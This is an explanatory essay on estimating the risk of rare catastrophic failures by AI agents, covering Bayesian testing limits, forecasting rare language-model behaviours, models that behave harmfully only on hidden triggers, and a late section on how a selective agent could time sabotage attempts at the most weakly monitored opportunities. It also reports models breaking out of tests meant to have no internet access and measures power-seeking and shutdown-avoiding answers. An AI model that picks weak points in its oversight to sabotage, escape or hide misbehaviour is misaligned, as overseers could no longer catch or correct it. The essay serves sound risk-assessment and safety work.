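Suppose the analyst gives a 90% chance that the agent can't fail in the way under study, and spreads the other 10% uniformly over all possible failure rates. Before the test, her odds that it can't fail are 9 to 1. If the agent can fail, its chance of passing all 300 runs is 1 in 301 under this prior. Passing all 300 runs therefore multiplies the odds by 301, to about 2,700 to 1, and the chance of a failure in the next 30,000 runs drops to 0.04%.

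So the same 300 clean runs support a risk of 99% or 0.04%, depending on the prior. The second figure depends as much on how she distributed the remaining 10% as on her strong belief in safety. A uniform distribution puts nearly all of that 10% on failure rates such as 20% or 70%, which would show up early in a test of 300 runs. It puts very little on the rates that should worry her, which are too low to show up in 300 runs but high enough to show up in 30,000.

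A more cautious analyst could keep the 90% and place the whole remaining 10% on a single rate p, chosen to make the answer as bad as possible. Writing q for 1 − p, the chance of at least one failure is then

0.1 × q^300 × (1 − q^30,000) / (0.9 + 0.1 × q^300)

The numerator is the chance that the agent can fail, passes the test and then fails in use. The denominator is the chance that the agent passes the test, whether or not it can fail. The result is highest, at 9.5%, when p is about 1 in 6,400. An agent with that failure rate has a 95% chance of passing the test and then a 99% chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000 runs. In this case, passing the test barely reduces the original 10% doubt.

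### Conservative Bayesian inference

This procedure is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software safety engineering. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced the method, which lets assessors state only the part of a prior they can defend and then gives the most pessimistic claim that the evidence allows. This helps because assessors find it hard to state a full prior that contains all of their beliefs and nothing else.

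Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how others developed the idea. Strigini and Povyakalo derived the lowest probability that a system's next m executions all succeed, given a run of successes and earlier evidence that the system is very reliable. Zhao and colleagues started with partial confidence that a system is free of faults and partial confidence that it is at least very reliable, and calculated how operational testing raises confidence that it is free of faults.

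Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability for each, but not how that probability is spread within it. The worst-case prior then puts all of each interval's probability on a single point. With two intervals, the first containing only a rate of zero, their formula gives the 9.5%. If the assessor were 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in a million, rather than exactly zero, the worst case would be about 12%. As the intervals become narrower and more numerous, the answer approaches the one from a fully stated prior.

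The table compares the four priors for longer tests. Each entry is the chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000 runs, after a test without failures.

| Clean test runs | Uniform | Jeffreys | 90% "cannot fail", rest uniform | 90% "cannot fail", rest at the worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99% | 90% | 0.04% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 91% | 70% | 0.003% | 7.3% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 29% | 0.0002% | 2.6% |
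| 300,000 | 9% | 5% | under 0.00001% | 0.4% |

Testing lowers the worst case substantially only once the test is about as long as the use it has to cover. The earlier estimate from three incidents depended much less on the prior because the data included some failures and because it projected from 141,006 runs to only 10,000, rather than to a hundred times the length of the test.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only with respect to a particular claim and a particular set of observations. If the claim covered the next 300 runs instead of the next 30,000, the most unfavourable failure rate would be about 1 in 400, and the risk would be 2.6%. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and have a constant failure rate. Salako and Muhammad report earlier results in which small departures from independence made a large difference.

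The biggest weakness is the analyst's 90% confidence in "cannot fail", because everything in the last column depends on it and a test of 300 runs can't establish it. For a short program, an assessor might point to a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. It is much less clear what would justify the same confidence that an AI agent can never attempt something harmful. If the analyst were only 50% confident, the worst case after 300 clean runs would be about 48%.

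Extra testing can't fully make up for a weak starting belief. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of self-driving cars that move to a new setting. After 200 clean scenarios there, the conservative confidence is 0.844 if the cars have no earlier record. A thousand clean scenarios in the old setting raise it to about 0.899, where it levels off, and that limit depends on the prior beliefs.

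### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

The best-known argument that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates is from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They had in mind requirements such as the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing and that the observer has no prior opinion about its failure rate. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

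t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after any clean period, the program has an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. An observer would need to see a billion clean hours before the program had an even chance of surviving a billion more. The formula is practically the same as the one for a uniform prior, and after 300 clean runs it again gives a 1% chance that the next 30,000 will all be clean.

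An observer who wants to claim more than the test alone supports must already hold a strong belief in the system. For example, if the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure and the test lasts only a thousand, the observer must practically believe the claim before testing starts.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, and found that each kind had limits. For example, if a developer's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it works the eleventh time is 11/12, or 92%. That is well short of near certainty, and it holds only if the new system resembles the old ones. Combining a good record with a long test without failures helps, but not dramatically.

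They suggested designing the surrounding system so that less depends on the software. British nuclear guidelines at the time didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. The company in the invented example could similarly lower the risk by giving the agent fewer opportunities to misbehave, without having to prove that it almost never does.

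### Replies to the argument

Daniels and Tudor think the usual statistical models are rarely justified in assuming that a program has the same chance of failing every time it runs. They describe a program that works perfectly 65,535 times and then is certain to fail on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February, so it could run without a fault for 35,040 hours from March 2016 and fail the next day. The formulas also treat running a million copies for an hour the same as running one copy for a million hours, although the two are not equivalent.

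These examples are convincing, but they make tests without failures weaker evidence, so they don't support claiming a very low failure rate from testing. Daniels and Tudor would rely on other evidence that software is safe before it enters service. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, answer such objections by asking how anyone could decide which development practices give better assurance without estimating how often the resulting systems fail.

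Another reply accepts the statistics but requires confidence over a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that to certify an aircraft type, regulators need confidence only in, say, its first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying, rather than its whole life. A reasonable belief that the software has no faults, together with modest flight testing, may be enough for that. Six months without failures then become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars, "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period.

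For the invented company, this would mean accepting a worst-case risk of 2.6% for the next 300 runs instead of 9.5% for the next 30,000. If those 300 runs had no failures, it could do another 600 at the same worst-case risk. But if the company intends to complete all 30,000 runs whatever happens short of a catastrophe, dividing them into stages doesn't change the chance that one of them ends in catastrophe. Staging helps when an early failure would do less harm, or when the company would stop in response to lesser warning signs.

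In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheaper computing lets engineers simulate far more tests than in 1993. The main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment is sound and recognises failures. They also deny having proposed a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 in 10,000, for all software. What an assessor can claim depends on the system and the available evidence.

The limit is less severe for some inputs to a risk figure than for the figure itself. The company can't observe 30 million tasks, but it can stage 200 attacks to test its overseers. If they missed ten, the exact 95% range for the miss rate would be 2.4% to 9.0%. With the other inputs unchanged, that range would put the probability of catastrophe in the invented year between 5% and 16%. The 1993 paper warns that calculating a system's reliability from its parts requires the right model of how they interact,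 and parts often fail together.

The attempt rate is harder to measure, because the testers have to wait for the agent to make an attempt on its own. Even 300 runs without an attempt would be barely enough evidence against the 1% rate that the example assumes. If the true rate were 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 runs without an attempt to show that it was no higher.

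## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

The rule of three uses only whether each test run failed, which wastes information when testing language models. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. The probability that a query produces the bad behaviour is called its elicitation probability, and it varies from query to query.

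Suppose that 1% of the queries a model receives have an elicitation probability of 1%, and that the rest have a probability of zero. A test that asks 1,000 queries once each would include about ten risky ones and have a 90% chance of showing no failures. In a deployment of a million queries, the model would fail about 100 times. Testers who asked each of the 1,000 queries 500 times would probably find all ten risky ones.

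Testers can sometimes calculate the probability of a failure without seeing it happen. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Testers with access to these probabilities can calculate that a model has, say, a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular harmful sentence.

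Language models often have a low but non-zero probability of complying with a harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When they took one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

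### Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to 100,000

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. With 1,000 test queries and 100,000 queries in deployment, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
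3. Take the ten highest scores. About 1 query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, about 2 in 1,000 as high as the second, and so on.
4. Plot the logarithms of these fractions against the scores and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to 1 in 100,000, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest query in the deployment.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction. Suppose that this fraction is a half, and that the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, or 10^−8. The exponent then halves at each step:

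| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

With these invented numbers, a test with one response per query would almost certainly show no failures, but the forecast is that the deployment will include a query with a 10% chance of producing the behaviour.

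The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in a nearly straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this pattern. They motivate the assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove the assumption.

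The same line gives three forecasts. The first is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries. This matters if someone can repeat the worst query, since a probability of 1% becomes 63% after 100 tries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

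aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula for many independent tasks, except that each query has its own p.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test forecasts of misuse, Jones and colleagues used ten topics about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each. The researchers drew small test sets from these, made forecasts, and compared them with what happened on much larger sets. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

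Their comparison method fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. It depends mainly on ordinary queries, and it did much worse:

| Forecast for misuse | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 240) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |

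The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The direction of the error matters too, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time.

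Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings that would be just as harmful. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled many responses to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. In cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast gave the right warning 75% of the time.

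The experiments on misaligned actions are closer to the attempt rate in a risk figure. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job. With each prompt, it answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself or important information elsewhere. Forecasts from the line missed the highest probability of a misaligned answer by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. On questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the line's advantage was smaller where a forecast was most needed. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions might not reflect its behaviour on open-ended tasks. The questions are even less like the long tasks an agent carries out.

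### Sampling rare outputs efficiently

The method needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and ordinary sampling is an expensive way to get one. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, then 500 responses have a 95% chance of containing no failures. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it runs, sample responses from that version, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often. The corrected estimate is the average, over all sampled responses, of

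(1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version)

For example, if half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the two models differ too much, the ratios vary widely and so do the estimates. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the version that keeps the variation lowest, partly by blending the unsafe model with the original.

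The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. But even 10,000 ordinary samples measure rare outputs imprecisely. If ten of the responses are harmful, the 95% range for the true probability is 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out queries with no harmful responses in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low to check by ordinary sampling.

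Angell and colleagues then used another model to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, for 7,725 queries in total. The rewordings weren't designed to get past the tested model's safeguards, yet they often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

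To predict the risk from unseen queries, the researchers used 30% of the 7,725 as a test set and the other 70% as a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

For instance, if 1 test query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, the chance that at least one new query does is 63% among 1,000 queries and 99% among 5,000. Angell and colleagues report that these predictions closely matched the deployment set at various thresholds.

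This was much easier than the task Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The researchers also appear to have split the rewordings individually, in which case nearly every original request had versions in both sets. The formula can't predict anything worse than the worst test query. If no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however large n is. Angell and colleagues chose to use the observed distribution instead of a fitted line. They suggest their estimates could improve the extrapolation method, which would otherwise rely on the probability of one specific answer.

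Their approach requires access to the model's internal workings and a reliable judge of what counts as harmful. They tested it only on single responses from models that don't reason step by step before answering. Extending it to agents would mean applying the correction across a whole sequence of actions and simulating the users who respond to those actions.

### What every forecast assumes

Extrapolation requires the test queries to come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of queries, not in their kind, and note that users may adapt their queries to the model. The test must also be large enough for its highest scores to lie in the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Finally, the line must continue to hold beyond the range of the test, so extrapolation can't predict a sudden change in the model's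 behavior on a kind of query too rare to appear in the test set.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) checked the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, so it can't be relied on to err on the high side, as it tended to in the earlier experiments.

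They trace the error to three causes:

- **Chance in which queries the test set contains.** With ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, this makes the forecast too high on average.
- **Curvature.** If the true scores bend away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low.
- **Missing kinds of query.** If a rare, dangerous kind appears in deployment but not in the test, the forecast is too low, possibly by a large amount.

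A larger test is less likely to miss a dangerous kind of prompt, but it still can. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, while a deployment with ten billion would include about a hundred.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

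Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they use the test scores to forecast the worst scores in the simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

The researchers tried this on a language model with a secret password that users try to extract, and on an agent that moves around a grid while avoiding traps. In both, they made the most dangerous kind of task so rare that the test set usually contained none. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for the password and 14 for the grid, so the errors themselves were roughly eight and four times smaller. Training the models only to be safer reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6 for the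 password but 15 for the grid. The new method therefore had no advantage on the grid until the researchers also corrected the forecasts for systematic bias.

A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In one early run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore normally block any adjustment that directly raises a task's risk score. With this protection, training also made the worst failures much less likely.

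The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 overall and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in the training. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password after the part of the response that the score measures. They checked 8,064 longer responses from each of several versions of one model for this. The untrained version revealed the password in 388 responses, and the trained version in none.

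### Triggers that testers cannot find

All of these forecasts depend on test queries that bring the model at least slightly closer to failing. If a model behaves harmfully only when its input contains one particular 20-digit number, its elicitation probability on every other input could be practically zero, and the ten highest scores would then contain no information about the number.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. If the inputs that trigger such a suggestion are rare enough, even billions of samples may include none. The centre is particularly concerned about a model that only pretends to be harmless during training. Such a model would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, so it would be more likely to behave catastrophically than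 a harmless model, though perhaps too rarely to show up in any test.

Importance sampling over inputs doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that this method is at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the behaviour. When ordinary sampling finds no trigger, the estimate is zero whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

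The centre's alternative is to estimate the probability from the model's internal structure. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, and nobody has to find an input that activates them all. Assuming independence is a serious weakness, since features that respond to the same thing will often be active together. The centre acknowledged that its methods hadn't yet beaten importance sampling.

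Wu and Hilton compared searching for triggering inputs with extrapolating from a model's internal values as ways to estimate how often very small language models would choose a particular rare token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 10^−9 and 10^−5, using about four billion samples per model and type of input, but let each method run the model only 65,536 times. Searching generally worked better than extrapolating, and both worked better than ordinary sampling.

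More recent results are less favourable to searching. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that for the rarest tokens, searching often found no trigger and so gave an estimate of zero, while the best existing internal method tended to overestimate. The paper's new method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance, given the previous step, have a combined probability of one in a billion. This method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but the older internal method could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

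Wrongly estimating the attempt rate as zero is the worst of these errors, because it makes the whole risk estimate zero. Overestimating the rate is less of a problem for a safety case, as long as the estimated risk stays below the limit.

### The missing error bars

Jones and colleagues give each forecast as a single number without a range. They list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made, along with checks on whether the line fits and whether the test set has reached the tail. They also acknowledge that forecasts based on ten queries are sensitive to which queries are in the test.

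A simplified version of the invented example, with a line through two points, shows how sensitive the forecast is to a single measurement. The measured probabilities of 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 led to a forecast of 10%. If the second measurement were 1 in 50,000, the forecast would be 2.4%, and if it were 1 in 2,000, 27%. Using ten points makes the line steadier, but all ten come from the same small part of the test.

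A company could get a rough range by resampling its test queries and repeating the forecast, but this would capture only some of the uncertainty. When Jones and colleagues averaged their misuse forecasts of behaviour frequency over many random test sets, the error fell from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude. Chance in the choice of queries therefore seems to explain about half of the original error, and the rest would remain however often the company resampled. Resampling also can't add kinds of query missing from the test.

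The range should probably widen as the forecast extrapolates further. For aggregate risk, the average error of forecasts made from 1,000 test queries grew from 1.14 orders of magnitude at 10,000 deployment queries to 1.36 at 500,000. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would be too expensive. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude.

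Even the errors seen at shorter range are large for a risk estimate. An error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of 20. If the 1% attempt rate in the invented deployment could be off by that much in either direction, the probability of catastrophe over the year could be anywhere from 0.5% to 86%.

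## How many real opportunities are there, and what if the agent chooses among them?

In the invented example, the agent does a million tasks a year and has 1,000 opportunities to cause the catastrophe. Another company could give the same agent a million tasks with ten opportunities, or with 50,000, depending on what the agent can reach and how closely people check its work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two extremes. If models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review whatever they produce, the company considers sabotage with very serious consequences very unlikely. If models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, it considers such sabotage highly plausible.

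An error in the number of opportunities changes the expected number of catastrophes by the same factor. If the true number of opportunities is between 300 and 3,000, the probability of catastrophe in the hypothetical year is between 3% and 26%.

### Three ways to count

The most direct way to count real opportunities is to sample the logs and judge, for each task, whether the agent could have caused the catastrophe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents to assess, among other things, whether the agents' actions were risky. Counting opportunities is harder than assessing actions, because logs record what an agent did, not what it could have done. For example, an agent that corrects a typo in a settings file may also have been able to change the settings, but the log would not show this.

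Opportunities are also rare. A random sample of 1,000 tasks from the million has a 37% chance of containing none of the 1,000 opportunities. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100, enough to estimate the total to within roughly 20%, but people can't read that many transcripts. If an AI classifier reads them instead and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand, it doubles the count. Sampling also misses whatever the company doesn't log. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about how other organisations use its models than about how it uses them itself.

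A company can instead map permissions, listing every system the agent's accounts can reach and marking those where an action could lead to the catastrophe. This finds opportunities that no agent has approached yet, but it doesn't show how often they arise, and it misses harm that needs no special permission. For example, Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes altering the results of AI safety research, which an agent could do using only the data it was asked to analyse. A map can also be wrong. The break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access, so a map based on the intended setup would have shown no opportunities.

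Experts can identify routes that neither logs nor permissions reveal. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 listed nine pathways to catastrophe and rated how often a model would have to misbehave to complete each one. The rating was high for diffuse sandbagging and low for planting a hidden weakness in code. These ratings can help an analyst decide what to count, but they don't give the number of opportunities, and Anthropic said it didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. Such lists also depend on who draws them up and when. The February 2026 report names eight pathways and no longer lists leaks of the company's secrets separately.

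The methods work better together. The company can use a permission map to identify the few accounts with dangerous access, then sample their logs much more heavily than those of other accounts.

### When a few projects hold most of the opportunities

According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*, software engineering accounts for around half of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface, and sectors such as sales and finance account for a few percent each. Opportunities to cause a catastrophe are probably even more concentrated than agent activity, since most software projects have nothing to do with critical systems.

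Suppose the invented company has 1,000 projects and ten of them hold 100 opportunities each. Someone who counts the opportunities in 100 randomly chosen projects has a 35% chance of picking none of the ten and concluding there are no opportunities. They have a 39% chance of picking exactly one, which gives the right total of 1,000, and a 26% chance of picking two or more and estimating at least 2,000. If every project held one opportunity instead, any sample of 100 would give the right total.

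Clustering affects the outcomes as well as the count. An agent's behaviour may depend on the project, for instance because of how someone worded the instructions. If each of the ten projects has a 1% chance of leading the agent to make an attempt at all 100 of that project's opportunities, the average is still ten attempts a year and the expected number of catastrophes is still 0.1. But about 90% of years have no attempts, and nearly all the others have 100, with a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. The overall probability of catastrophe in a year falls from 9.5% to 6.2%, but years with at least one catastrophe have 1.6 on average instead of 1.05.

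### The weakest of many points

So far the agent has made its attempts without considering how well each opportunity is guarded. Selectivity is an agent's tendency to act only at opportunities where it expects to succeed. Selectivity makes no difference when overseers miss the same share of attempts everywhere, such as 5%. In practice the miss rate probably varies, because some systems have better logs or more attentive reviewers than others.

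The beta distribution, which earlier described an analyst's beliefs about a failure rate, can also describe this variation. With parameters 1 and 19 it has an average of 5%, and the share of opportunities with a miss rate below m is

1 − (1 − m)^19

Half of the opportunities then have a miss rate below 3.6%, and about 1 in 70 has one above 20%. If the agent has n opportunities, the chance that all of them are below m is

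(1 − (1 − m)^19)^n

The value of m at which this chance is 50% is the typical (median) miss rate at the weakest point. Results like this, about the highest or lowest values in a sample, are part of a branch of statistics called order statistics.

| Number of opportunities | Typical miss rate at the weakest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 32% |

If a test staged 200 attacks at randomly chosen opportunities, about ten would be missed, giving a miss rate of 5%. That rate is correct for an agent that acts at random, but an agent that knows the weakest of the 1,000 opportunities faces a miss rate more than six times as high. The difference would be even larger if 50 of the opportunities were unwatched and the other 950 perfectly guarded. The average would still be 5%, but an agent that knew which were unwatched would never be caught.

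In the invented example, the transfer discount doubles the 32% to 64%, and a tenth of uncaught attempts succeed. One attempt at the weakest point therefore has a 6.4% chance of causing the catastrophe, compared with 1% at a random point.

### Fewer attempts, each more dangerous

A selective agent also passes up most of its opportunities. If it makes one attempt a year, at the weakest point, the risk is 6.4% whether or not the company would stop at the first catch. For ten attempts at random, the risk was 9.5% if the company didn't stop at the first catch and 1.1% if it did.

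The agent could pick the weakest of a year's opportunities only if it knew them all in advance. More realistically, it meets them one at a time and has to decide whether to wait for a better one. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) describe a terrorist with this choice, who attacks only on a day when the chance of success reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold and so waits longer for an attack that is more likely to succeed.

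The table applies a similar rule to the invented deployment. The agent knows exactly what miss rate tests measured for each opportunity, and it makes an attempt wherever that rate is above its threshold.

| Threshold | Attempts a year, on average | Miss rate after discount | Risk if deployment continues | Risk if it ends at first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% | 1.1% |
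| 10% | 135 | 29% | 98% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 14 | 48% | 50% | 8.4% |
| 25% | 4.2 | 58% | 22% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 1.1 | 67% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 0.06 | 86% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the company ignores the attempts it catches, patience only lowers the risk, because the agent gives up attempts and gains nothing in return. If the company stops the first time it catches one, the most dangerous agent is moderately patient, since a more patient agent mostly waits for an opportunity that never comes. With a threshold of about 25%, the agent makes around four attempts a year and the risk is 10.4%, over nine times the risk from an agent that tries every opportunity.

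A low attempt rate therefore isn't reassuring by itself. Four attempts in 1,000 opportunities are fewer than the ten in the original example, but with stopping the risk would be about ten times as high.

The agent's knowledge matters as much as its patience. Suppose the agent still averages 4.2 attempts a year but is wrong about some of the points it considers weak, so that those attempts fall on random opportunities. If it is wrong every time, the risk with stopping is 1.1%, the same as for an unselective agent. If it is right a quarter of the time, the risk is 2.6%, and if it is right half of the time, 4.6%. The agent has to be right nearly every time for the risk to reach the full 10.4%, because each wrong guess will probably get it shut down.

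The argument in Anthropic's 2025 report relied partly on Opus 4 making mistakes of this sort. To sabotage the company's safety research with a few well-chosen actions, the model would have had to find opportunities that were both important and unlikely to lead to detection, and misjudging how closely people were watching could have exposed it. In Anthropic's tests, it was extremely poor at choosing when to act under intermittent monitoring, though somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored situations obviously differed. Anthropic also thought that any attempts would most likely come in strange contexts that disrupted the model's usual behaviour, and that these contexts were somewhat unlikely to coincide with the best opportunities for sabotage. This amounts to arguing that the agent would choose almost at random. That is plausible for a model that misbehaves because it is confused,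 but much weaker for one that pursues a goal consistently. Anthropic also wasn't highly confident that its tests had drawn out all of Opus 4's ability.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued for years about whether an attacker's behaviour can be modelled as a fixed probability. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of terrorist attacks with any of 28 pathogens. It used an event tree, a diagram of possible sequences of events from the decision to attack to the resulting harm. Experts supplied probabilities for the steps, including the terrorists' decisions.

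The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and concluded that the department shouldn't base decisions on it until the faults were corrected. The council said that treating terrorists' decisions purely as random events, like earthquakes, was a "fundamental problem". Terrorists observe the defences and adjust, so the probability that they choose a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The council also wanted the department to drop the calculation for repeated attacks, because every assumption in the model would change after a first attack.

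Five members of the review committee restated the case in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), which applies the department's method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and to the use of planes as weapons, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. That small product doesn't by itself discredit the method, because any one detailed scenario is improbable and a proper event tree adds up all of them. The fault is that the experts' probabilities don't rise when a plan becomes easier or more damaging, as a terrorist's interest in it would.

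Brown and Cox show that the attacker's knowledge can change which defence is best. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with 60%. Without defences, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, saving 900,000 lives if the attacker uses that plan and succeeds, or lightly against both, saving 800,000 whichever plan succeeds. If the attacker knows no more than the defender, he picks B, and the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, he uses B 60% of the time and falls back on A otherwise. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and light protection against both saves 576,000.

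They add that the risk would be lowest if the attacker could find out about both plans, because he would sometimes learn that neither works and decide not to attack. On their own figures, he would attack only 72% of the time, but every attack would succeed, whereas the uninformed attacker always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. Better information reduces the number of attacks but increases the number of successes, as selectivity can in an AI deployment.

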